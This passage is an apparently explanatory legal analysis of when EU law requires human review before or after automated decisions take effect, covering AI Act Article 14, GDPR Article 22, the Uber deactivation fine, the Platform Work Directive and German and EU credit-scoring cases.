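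One of AESIA's two worked examples is an insulin pump for which a doctor must approve each dose. The other, which is closer to the mortgage case, is a system that proposes how much aid a family should receive. An official validates each amount against the family's economic and social circumstances. AESIA reasons that the aid decision is not urgent enough to justify skipping the official, and that its impact on the family is too large. However, the guide is not legally binding, and it recommends a hold without saying that the Act requires one.

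Besides a hold, there are other ways to act before a decision takes effect. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) examines AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little human involvement. It concludes that if reacting to an agent's actions is not effective enough, Article 14 would oblige providers to design for oversight that people exercise in advance, by limiting what the agent may do. In lending, for example, a provider could build a system that can approve loans by itself but cannot refuse anyone.

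Article 14 mentions a hold only in paragraph 5, which weakens the hold reading. A provider has to work out for itself whether its system needs a hold, and a court could easily disagree.

### Testing both against "appropriate and proportionate"

Paragraph 4 requires providers to enable overseers to do the things it lists "as appropriate and proportionate". That phrase qualifies the list of abilities, not the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. A provider can use it to choose between abilities, or to give overseers a simpler tool where little is at stake. A provider could also cite it in support of the correction reading, arguing that holding outputs would cost too much, but it would be odd if proportionality could make oversight ineffective.

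For a borrower who is refinancing a home and has no deadline, correcting a refusal later is proportionate, so the correction reading gives a sensible result. Requiring the bank to hold every such refusal for review would burden it for almost no benefit.

The courier's case is different because a later correction cannot restore a lost shift. If correcting a decision afterwards counted as overriding it, oversight would help people who can wait but not those with the least time. This is the opposite of Article 14(3), which calls for stronger measures where risks are greater.

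The hold reading also gives poor results if applied literally. In the mortgage case, a held refusal would have helped the woman no more than one already sent, because she needed a quick review either way.

The most defensible reading is therefore narrower than a duty to hold every output for review. Where a provider can foresee that an output will cause irreversible harm, it must design the system so that a reviewer has a realistic opportunity to act before the harm occurs. For a loan refusal, this may only mean a fast route for urgent complaints. For a shift cancelled ten minutes before it starts, no reviewer can be fast enough, so the system must either hold the output for review or be unable to produce it. "Reverse" keeps its meaning on this reading, because many effects can still be undone, and Article 14(5) remains a special rule for remote biometric identification, which the lawmakers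 trusted less.

No court has had to decide the point, because Article 14 does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. A court might well give more weight to Article 14(5) and accept correction after a decision has taken effect.

Even where Article 14 requires a hold, the hold alone does not amount to oversight. Baum and Laux argue that someone who has to approve each decision is a component of the process, and that approving without judgement does not make that person an overseer. The same employee can be both approver and overseer, but may then find it hard to stay critical of a process they are also running. Baum and Laux therefore suggest adding a more independent layer, such as a colleague who looks for patterns across many approvals.

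### From the provider's risk file to the deployer's staff

The narrower reading depends on what a provider can foresee. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life and to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The recital on Article 9, which Punzi and colleagues reproduce, includes risks from the interaction between a system and its environment. A company that sells mortgage scoring software can know that homebuyers have deadlines, even though it cannot know about one woman's Friday deadline.

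Article 9 also ranks the ways to address a risk. The provider must first eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. Measures to control any remaining risk come next, followed by information and, where appropriate, training for the deployer. A provider that recognises the danger of late review should therefore consider changing when refusals take effect before it relies on warnings to the bank's employees.

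Punzi and colleagues ask providers to match each identified risk, including each misuse scenario, with a specific oversight measure. This would help identify overrides that come too late. For example, if a provider lists the risk that a buyer loses the property before anyone reviews the refusal, letting staff reverse the refusal does not convincingly address it.

The provider then has to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow those instructions. A hold could therefore become binding on a bank through the instructions. If they require an officer to check certain refusals before they go out, a bank that skips the check breaches Article 26. If they include only a function for cancelling refusals, the bank can wait three weeks to review complaints and still comply.

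Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The employee who cancelled the mortgage refusal had the competence and authority to do it, but the bank did not have enough reviewers, or a way to put urgent cases first. "Necessary support" could be read to include time. But Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures, and a bank would no doubt cite this to defend its staffing.

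This leaves a gap between the provider, which does not control how many people the bank employs, and the bank, which may be unable to change when the software releases a refusal. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) identify a similar problem in *Automation bias in the AI Act*. They find that the Act's provision on automation bias focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The context of use also contributes to late review, and the Act's most detailed oversight rules likewise apply to the provider.

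Article 26(5) gives the deployer a duty that corresponds to the stop function. The deployer must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that use according to the instructions presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Punzi and colleagues suggest recording the time between the first warning in the logs and the suspension. A regulator could use that figure to see how long the bank kept producing doubtful refusals, but not how many applicants had lost something in the meantime. The duty to suspend use does not require the bank to find those applicants.

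### Authority, comprehension and environment

Melanie Fink, an associate professor of European law at Leiden, analyses Article 14 in a chapter of a 2026 commentary on the Act. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Fink groups the requirements for "effective" oversight under three markers: the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment.

In the mortgage case, the environment failed, if the queue of complaints counts as part of it. Article 14 covers comprehension in three of its five abilities and comes close to covering authority in point (d), but it covers working conditions much less. Paragraph 3 mentions the "context of use", which is probably the best textual basis for requiring a provider to consider queues.

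Fink also warns against expecting too much of human oversight. In a podcast summarised by Leiden University, she describes civil servants who are formally responsible for AI-assisted decisions but lack the time or understanding to influence them, which she thinks sets them up to fail. In her view, people are not very good at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate but are better at giving the affected person a hearing.

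This affects the choice between correction and a hold. If Fink is right, a bank that holds refusals overnight so that an officer can check the scores may catch few errors, because the officer has no reason to doubt a debt on the file that the applicant would immediately recognise as a mistake. A hold is therefore likely to be more useful if the bank tells the applicant about the intended refusal and its reason, and considers the reply before the refusal takes effect. Article 14 does not require the overseer to speak to the person concerned.

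Fink ends her chapter with the limits of human oversight and cautions against assuming that a human in the loop makes decisions safer or fairer. She does not want human involvement to become an excuse for weakening other safeguards. For someone facing an irreversible effect, the accuracy of the data may well matter more than any override.

### The draft standard and the missing guidance

A harmonised European standard could settle much of this in practice. At the start of 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still treating oversight as part of a wider draft that also covered logging and transparency. Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October.

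The draft's table of contents shows that it covers timing, with a clause on the "reaction timeframe" in the section on risk management and others on overload and on cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft treats "disregard", "override" and "reverse" as separate functions with their own requirements, and has a fourth clause on moving to a safe state.

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Prior approval is not among these general categories, though the section on remote biometric identification has a clause on technically preventing unreviewed outputs. This structure resembles the correction reading, with prior review reserved for the systems in Article 14(5). But a strict reaction timeframe could rule out retrospective review for fast-acting systems, which would have much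 the same effect as a hold. The outcome will depend on the wording of the final clauses.

Comments on the draft may not change the first edition much. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up their AI standards. If members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, the two bodies can skip the formal vote, publish the standard and deal with the comments in the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that the procedure applies to six of the most delayed drafts and that the bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026. That date now looks optimistic for the oversight standard, since the draft was still open for comment in early October. Even the separate risk management draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to CEN members for enquiry only in May.

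Even with a standard, regulators would still have to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how effective oversight is. A checklist can confirm that a system has a function for reversing refusals, but a regulator would need dates from real cases or a realistic trial to find out whether reviewers use it before applicants lose anything.

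Article 96 of the Act also requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The draft guidelines it published in May 2026 concern classification. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have issued guidelines on what Article 14 requires of an override or how quickly an overseer must be able to carry one out.

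## The data protection rule against fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR generally bans organisations from letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect people, whether or not the software counts as AI. It has applied since May 2018, while nobody can rely on Article 14 of the AI Act yet.

### The ban, its exceptions and the safeguards

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions with legal effects include cancelling a contract, denying a welfare benefit and barring someone from entering a country. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement as examples of decisions with similarly significant effects.

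Organisations must comply with the ban in Article 22 before anyone objects, although the word "right" could suggest that it applies only once somebody does. The EU's data protection authorities took this view in guidelines they adopted in 2018, as did the Court of Justice in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. If the ban depended on an objection, Article 22 would offer nothing more than later review.

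Paragraph 2 contains three exceptions. Software may decide alone if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards, or
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision, as paragraph 3 requires. If the organisation relies on a law instead, that law must contain its own safeguards, which can differ from those in paragraph 3. Under all three exceptions, paragraph 4 mostly keeps sensitive data, such as health records, out of the decision.

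### A person before the decision or a person afterwards

Suppose a delivery platform suspects a courier of fraud. Under Article 22, the platform can lawfully suspend the account in two ways. An employee can examine the case and decide before the suspension takes effect, in which case the ban on fully automated decisions does not apply. Or the software can suspend the courier by itself under one of the exceptions, and a human reviews the suspension afterwards only if the courier asks.

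In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 22 requires a gate unless an exception permits a switch. Without an exception, the platform cannot let the software decide and rely on its complaints desk to avoid the ban. Paragraph 3 requires human intervention on request for decisions that are still solely automated. If the chance of such intervention were enough to take a decision outside the ban, paragraph 3 would never apply.

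The safeguards can be slow, because Article 12(3) of the GDPR gives an organisation up to a month to tell someone what it has done about a request, and up to two months more if the requests are complex or numerous. It must also avoid undue delay, so a bank that leaves a six-minute check in a queue for weeks may breach the rule before the month is up. But the bank in the mortgage case answered within the month. If the contract exception covered its refusal, it could argue that it gave the woman everything Article 22 requires, even though she lost the flat.

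Prior review has a drawback for the person too. Once an employee has meaningfully participated in a decision, it is no longer solely automated, and the safeguards in paragraph 3 no longer apply. The courier can still ask for a copy of the data and have errors corrected, but has no right under Article 22 to have the decision reviewed again. That is fair if the employee examined the case properly. If the employee only glanced at it, the courier loses the right to later review after receiving almost no review beforehand.

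### What regulators count as meaningful involvement

The authorities addressed this problem in their 2018 guidelines, which their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), later endorsed. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, should consider all the relevant data, and must have some actual influence on the result. An employee who routinely applies whatever the software produces does not count. The authorities also expect organisations to record how far people are involved and at what stage.

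The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied much the same standard to Uber in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had been involved in the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

These criteria resemble the third of the four questions for a feasible override, about the reviewer's power and competence. The authorities set no minimum time per case, and it is hard to see how they could have, since checking for a missing document takes less time than checking an accusation of fraud. They also set no minimum rate of disagreement. A reviewer who confirms every output may have a very accurate system or may not be reading the files.

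The test applies to each decision separately. If the bank in the invented example sends out the 440 refusals a day that its staff cannot reach, those are solely automated decisions, however carefully its employees examined the rest. Staff could review every refusal by spending less time on each. A review that is too short becomes a token gesture, but nobody has fixed a minimum length, and an organisation under pressure will be tempted to make reviews as short as it can.

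### The Uber fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22. The case concerns drivers who lost their income as soon as software flagged them. Sterling reports for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that this is the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

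CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, traces the case to a collective complaint filed in France in 2020 and extended in 2021. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed it on behalf of 171 drivers. Because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, the Dutch authority led the investigation and worked with the French one. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU.

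The third decision concerns Uber's automated deactivation of driver accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the systems tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them. When a system flagged suspected fraud or a rating that was too low, it deactivated the account. The CNIL says there was no human intervention at all in these deactivations.

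The AP's findings cover two practices, and Uber answers them differently.

| | Suspected fraud | Low customer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of needless detours to raise the fare, or of accepting trips without meaning to complete them | Ratings below what Uber accepted |
| What the AP found | Software suspended accounts temporarily | Software suspended accounts temporarily, and removed drivers permanently if the ratings stayed low |
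| Uber's reply | The suspensions were usually brief, and no driver lost an account permanently without human review | Uber never automated permanent removal |
| What is in dispute | Mainly the law: does a brief suspension affect a driver significantly? | Mainly the facts: did a person decide on permanent removals? |

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It told Reuters that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings. That figure covers only one of the five years and leaves out the other practice, in which the software suspended drivers for suspected fraud. There could be far more of those drivers. However, the AP told Reuters that it had calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, so the amount reflects the company's size and is a poor guide to how much harm the drivers suffered.

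A spokesperson for Uber said that its policies include human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute a suspension. A dispute takes place after the suspension, so it can't make the original decision any less automated. The human reviews would help Uber's case only if employees carried them out before the accounts were suspended and had real influence over the outcome.

The AP also found that Uber had infringed Article 13 of the GDPR by not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. Drivers may therefore take longer to notice a problem. A driver who finds the app blocked may assume that an employee has looked at the evidence, and so may not think to ask for a human review.

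The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, reports that Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the decision, and that no court has given a final ruling. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Why a brief suspension still counted

Uber's best argument is probably about duration. A driver whose suspension ends within hours can carry on as before, which doesn't look much like being refused a loan.

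The CNIL answers that drivers whose accounts are blocked cannot make trips or earn money. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income." Neither explanation depends on how long the block lasted. The 2018 guidelines allow this view. Under them, a lasting effect is one sign that a decision is significant, but a decision can also qualify because it significantly affects someone's circumstances or choices.

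The Amsterdam District Court had reached a different conclusion in 2021. In a case brought by Uber drivers, it held that temporary blocks without a long-term or permanent effect did not significantly affect the drivers. The judges in the current appeal could reach the same conclusion, at least for the shortest suspensions.

The AP's argument is stronger when a suspension falls in working hours. A driver whom the software blocks at six on a Friday evening and reinstates at midnight gets the account back, but has missed what may be the busiest shift of the week. The loss begins at the same moment as the output, so there is no intervention window. Even a reviewer who answered complaints within an hour would be too late to save the first hour's fares. But it would be surprising if Article 22 covered a five-minute block while a driver retakes an identity photo.

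If the suspicion is right, a fast suspension stops a driver from overcharging more passengers. Under Article 22's exceptions, a platform would have to show that an automatic suspension was necessary for the contract or that a law authorised it. A detour that adds a few euros to a fare is a weak reason to skip human review, since the platform can refund the passenger, but evidence that a driver is dangerous would be a stronger one.

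### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since adopted a stricter rule for this kind of decision. Under the Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account or contract of a person who works through a digital labour platform, and any other decision that is equally harmful to them. The rule protects self-employed people as well as employees.

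The directive removes most of the argument in the Uber case. It expressly names suspension, so nobody has to ask whether a short suspension is significant enough. A platform also cannot use the worker's consent, or a claim that automation is necessary for the contract, to avoid involving a human.

| | Article 22 GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software suspends an account by itself | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Unlawful |
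| Reasons | Information about the logic of the automated decision | A written statement, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect |
| Reply to a request for review | One month, or up to three in some cases | Two weeks |
| Correction of a decision that infringed the worker's rights | No deadline of its own | Two weeks from the decision |
| Correction is no longer possible | A claim for damages under Article 82 | The platform must offer adequate compensation |

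The platform has two weeks from the request for review to reply, but two weeks from the original decision to correct a wrong decision. If it wrongly suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March and the correction by 15 March. A platform that takes the full two weeks to reply will miss the correction deadline.

Two weeks without work is still a long time for someone who lives on weekly earnings. The directive addresses this partly by requiring human involvement before a suspension, which should reduce the number of wrong ones, and partly through the duty in the table's last row, to offer compensation when the platform cannot correct the decision, as with a lost shift. The platform has to make the offer itself, so a courier does not need to win a lawsuit first. But the duty applies only where the decision infringed the worker's rights,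 and platforms and couriers are likely to disagree about when an honest mistake does so.

The directive does not define how closely the human has to look, so a platform might have an employee confirm suspensions in batches. However, platforms must employ enough people to oversee automated decisions. Those people need the competence, training and authority to override the decisions, and a platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. The right to a review does not cover self-employed workers who count as "business users" under the EU's older regulation on online platforms and their commercial customers.

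Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so a driver normally cannot invoke it against a private company until national law contains the rule. In any country that has missed the deadline, drivers who lose their accounts through automated decisions still depend mainly on Article 22.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission proposed a new version in November 2025, in a package of amendments to the EU's data rules. Legislators have not adopted this package, which is also called the Digital Omnibus but is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

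The Commission wants to replace the right at the start of Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that allows such decisions only where one of the three exceptions applies. It also wants the contract exception to apply even if a human could have taken the same decision.

EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from a network of European digital rights organisations, opposes both. It objects to the first because this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Logically, "not unless" and "only where" allow the same decisions. The wording could still matter in court, because judges usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and may be less strict with conditions for something the law permits.

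The change to the contract exception matters more. EDRi understands "necessary" to mean that the contract cannot work without automation, so efficiency or lower cost is not enough. It argues that the Commission's wording makes the test circular, because a company could design its service around automated decisions and then cite that design as proof that they are necessary. For example, a platform with no reviewers could say that it needs software to suspend drivers because it has no staff to do it.

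There is a serious argument on the other side. Given enough time, a person could take almost any decision that software takes. If that alone ruled out automation, the contract exception would hardly ever apply, and the legislators presumably meant it to have some effect. Even the data protection authorities accept in their 2018 guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for a job may need software to draw up a shortlist, although people could in theory read them all. The Commission presents its change as a matter of legal certainty, and the change would give some certainty to companies that now have to guess how a regulator will interpret "necessary".

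Business groups have complained more about the package as a whole than about this article. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* (June 2026), the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv accuses the member states of abandoning simplification. It says their changes leave companies with more uncertainty, more reliance on non-binding guidance and a more restrictive application of the rules.

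A wider contract exception would replace prior review with later review for someone facing an irreversible effect. The safeguards would still let that person ask for human review, but a company that must now have an employee review a decision before it takes effect could let the software act and wait for complaints. EDRi expects human review to become a formality in such systems, because reviewers who come in late often lack the information, time and authority to change much. A test that avoided both extremes would depend on whether prior review is practicable at the speed and scale the contract requires, regardless of the staff the company has hired.

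The change would not undo the Platform Work Directive, which has no contract exception for suspensions. Borrowers, tenants and job applicants have no such rule to protect them.

### Where the Council and Parliament stand

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the Commission's first change from early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council draft that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council presidency's next version, explained in April in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), still framed the rule as a right and kept the prohibition with limited exceptions, as several governments had demanded.

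The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), does keep the second change, at least in the preamble. There, the fact that a human could also take the decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it. The preamble adds that if several automated solutions are equally effective, the organisation should use the less intrusive one. That rule only compares automated solutions with each other, so it doesn't help a person who would prefer a human to decide.

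The presidency apparently did not regard this as a major reform. In June, it responded to complaints that the text simplified too little by listing 17 measures in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), and the list does not include Article 22. In the same note, it warned against using a simplification package to revise the GDPR's core principles.

The governments' ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) summarises the agreed changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22, which suggests that the June compromise survived. This is not proof, because the governments rewrote other parts between June and October. For example, they brought back an article on using personal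 data for AI that the presidency had dropped in the spring.

That article has drawn most of the criticism since. *AI*, by noyb, the Austrian privacy organisation founded by Max Schrems, attacks it as a "digital expropriation" because it would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. The objection is about which data companies may use. Permission to feed someone's data into a system would not by itself permit the system to suspend their account, because Article 22 separately governs whether software may decide alone. Still, if noyb is right about the clause's reach, people would have less control over the data behind automated decisions, including any errors in them.

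The European Parliament has no position yet. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. According to noyb, 248 from the centre-right EPP group alone would weaken privacy. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament cannot start negotiating a final text with the Council until then, so the present Article 22 will remain in force for some time.

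Data protection authorities will meanwhile apply this rule to job applicants, whom the Platform Work Directive does not protect. In the EDPB's coordinated enforcement action for 2027, national authorities will examine automated recruitment in parallel. They will have to decide how much human involvement is enough when software rejects most applicants before anyone reads their CVs. A late review is of little use to a wrongly rejected applicant, because somebody else may already have the job.

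## Automated loan refusals

The bank in the mortgage case scored the applicant itself, but lenders often buy the score from a credit agency, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments and predicts whether they will repay. The person who can find a mistake in the score then works for a different company from the person who can grant the loan.

### Who can change what

Suppose the woman's bank uses an outside agency. When she applies, the bank's software sends her name, date of birth and address to the agency. The agency's software matches these details with its records, calculates a score and returns it. The bank's software compares the score with the cut-off and emails her the refusal. Somebody could intervene at each step, but none of them has everything needed to correct the decision.

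| Step | Who could intervene | What they can change | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency matches her with its records | Agency employee | The data, by removing the other person's debt | Knowledge of her deadline |
| The agency calculates the score | Agency employee | The score, by having it recalculated | The power to grant a loan |
| The bank's software applies the cut-off | Manager at the bank | The rule, for example by sending low scores to staff instead of refusing | Knowledge of individual cases |
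| The refusal goes out | Credit officer | The decision on this loan | The data behind the score |

Only the credit officer can give the woman the loan, but the officer sees a low score from a normally reliable agency and has no reason to doubt it. An agency employee might notice at once that the debtor has a different date of birth, but can't approve the loan. Unless the officer accepts the woman's own proof that the debt isn't hers, both the officer and the employee have to act, and the time each takes counts against the same intervention window.

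Article 19 of the GDPR requires a credit agency that corrects someone's data to tell the companies that received it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A bank that is told about a correction does not have to reopen the loan application.

Where the override happens also matters if the applicant goes to a second bank that uses the same agency, because that bank will probably get the same bad score. A correction at the agency helps her at both banks, but if the first bank's officer just ignores the score and lends anyway, the second bank still gets the bad score.

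### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German credit agency. A bank refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

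OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that it can be, if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

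The judges went through the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies for a bank loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". A score with that much influence significantly affects the person.

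SCHUFA argued that the score only prepares a decision that the bank makes later. The Court of Justice thought this would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank would have to explain it but generally could not, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The ban on fully automated decisions and its safeguards would also not apply to the scoring, although the scoring largely determined the outcome.

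In practice, the gap could be even wider, because Article 22 would cover neither company if a bank employee considered each file just enough for the refusal to count as a human decision.

### Where the override has to be

Under the judgment, an agency whose scores are decisive needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22 for its own scoring. Whichever one it uses, it must also offer human intervention itself, because the judges expect national laws to include this safeguard too. So somebody at the agency must be able to look at a disputed score and change it.

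The bank still needs its own exception and safeguards if its software refuses applicants without meaningful human involvement, because the refusal is then a second automated decision. The borrower can therefore ask both the agency and the bank for human intervention. She may well need to ask both, because the agency can correct a score without anyone reconsidering the loan.

It is less clear which exception an agency could use. The Wiesbaden court considered only one German law a candidate, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. That section regulates how companies use scores, but not how agencies produce them, and the court seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court. Without an exception, an agency would need a person to examine each decisive score before sending it out, which is hardly practical for an agency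 that answers loan queries within seconds.

A score's legal status also depends on how the agency's customers use it. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One automatically refuses everyone below a cut-off, while officers at the other weigh the score together with payslips and savings. The score is an automated decision by SCHUFA in the first case, but probably not in the second. An agency therefore has a good reason to ask its customers not to rely too heavily on its scores. That would help borrowers if banks changed how they decide, but not if they only signed a contract clause promising to.

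The AI Act may create a similar division from December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify an agency's scoring system as high-risk even if another company uses the scores to decide. The agency is the deployer, so its staff would have to oversee the system. A bank that only compares a purchased score with a fixed cut-off may not be using an AI system, and the Act would then not require it to have anyone who can override the refusal. The Commission's approach to linked components might close this gap, but it is unclear how far that approach applies when separate companies run the components.

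### How German courts apply "draws strongly"

Since 2023, people who sue SCHUFA have had to show how heavily a company relied on the score, which is hard in practice because usually only the company knows.

Some lower courts made it fairly easy to show that a credit score was decisive. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a March 2025 judgment in which the Bamberg Regional Court inferred the Schufa score's decisive role from its commercial use and from letters from banks. The court accepted that a score can be decisive without being the only reason for a decision.

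Appeal courts required claimants to show more. OLG Nürnberg held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a mere possibility that the score had influenced someone was not enough. Three weeks later, OLG München refused in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) to order SCHUFA to stop scoring a person who had not set out a specific decision that rested decisively on the score.

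According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the Wiesbaden court found in November 2025 that SCHUFA had not properly explained a score of 85.96% to someone whose loan application then failed. SCHUFA had to disclose the specific factors and their weights. Such a score looks quite good to anyone who doesn't know the bank's cut-off, so a borrower would struggle to guess from it what was wrong.

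Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled on four SCHUFA cases on 21 October 2026. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) summarises the court's test as whether a company's decision on the contract depends decisively on the score. The judges set aside all four earlier judgments, and n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the cases go back to Dresden for a new hearing. SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more for now, but according to *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026), the ruling strengthens consumers' position when they have to prove their case.

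The rulings received little attention, partly because SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model they concern. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), considers it a mistake to dismiss the rulings as outdated and warns that they set a dangerous course. If borrowers have a right to an explanation of a score only once a company has relied on it, they can insist on that explanation only after a refusal.

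Anyone can ask a credit agency for a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR, whether or not a company has relied on a score. If the woman in the mortgage case had done this a couple of months before applying, she could have found the other person's debt before it affected her application. Checking early is sensible for anyone buying a home, although it makes the applicant responsible for finding the agency's mistakes.

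### The explanation a borrower needs

A borrower who doesn't know why she was refused can do little to contest the decision when she asks for a review. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused to sign or renew a €10-a-month contract with a woman called CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

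The agency told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. This explained little, and the information she received even suggested that her credit was good. Under the judgment, the agency must explain any difference between that result and the one behind the refusal.

The judges reasoned that people can't properly exercise their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it, so the GDPR gives them a right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result in their case. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must show which of the person's data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

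The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This would be the most useful answer for the woman in the mortgage case. If the agency told her that her score would have been 97% instead of 84% without a debt of €14,000, she would know which entry to dispute. However, the agency may not know the bank's cut-off, in which case only the bank could tell her whether 97% would have been enough for the loan.

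An agency also can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. This is a reasonable compromise, but it takes time. A final Austrian court decision of October 2019 entitled CK to a better explanation, but she was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. Even without a dispute, the GDPR's one-month limit for answering requests is longer than many buyers have to arrange a mortgage.

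### Human review under the Consumer Credit Directive

The new Consumer Credit Directive contains a right to human review specifically for borrowers. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer can then:

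- obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision,
- tell the lender their own point of view, and
- request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

The word "involves" makes this right broader than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. The borrower has this right even if a credit officer made the decision with the help of a score. She also doesn't have to prove that the score was decisive, which has been the main difficulty in the German cases.

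Article 18 doesn't suspend a refusal while the lender reviews it, and it sets no deadline for the review. Paragraph 9 requires the lender to tell the consumer about a refusal "without delay". Where applicable, the lender must also tell the consumer that the assessment relied on automated processing, that they have a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

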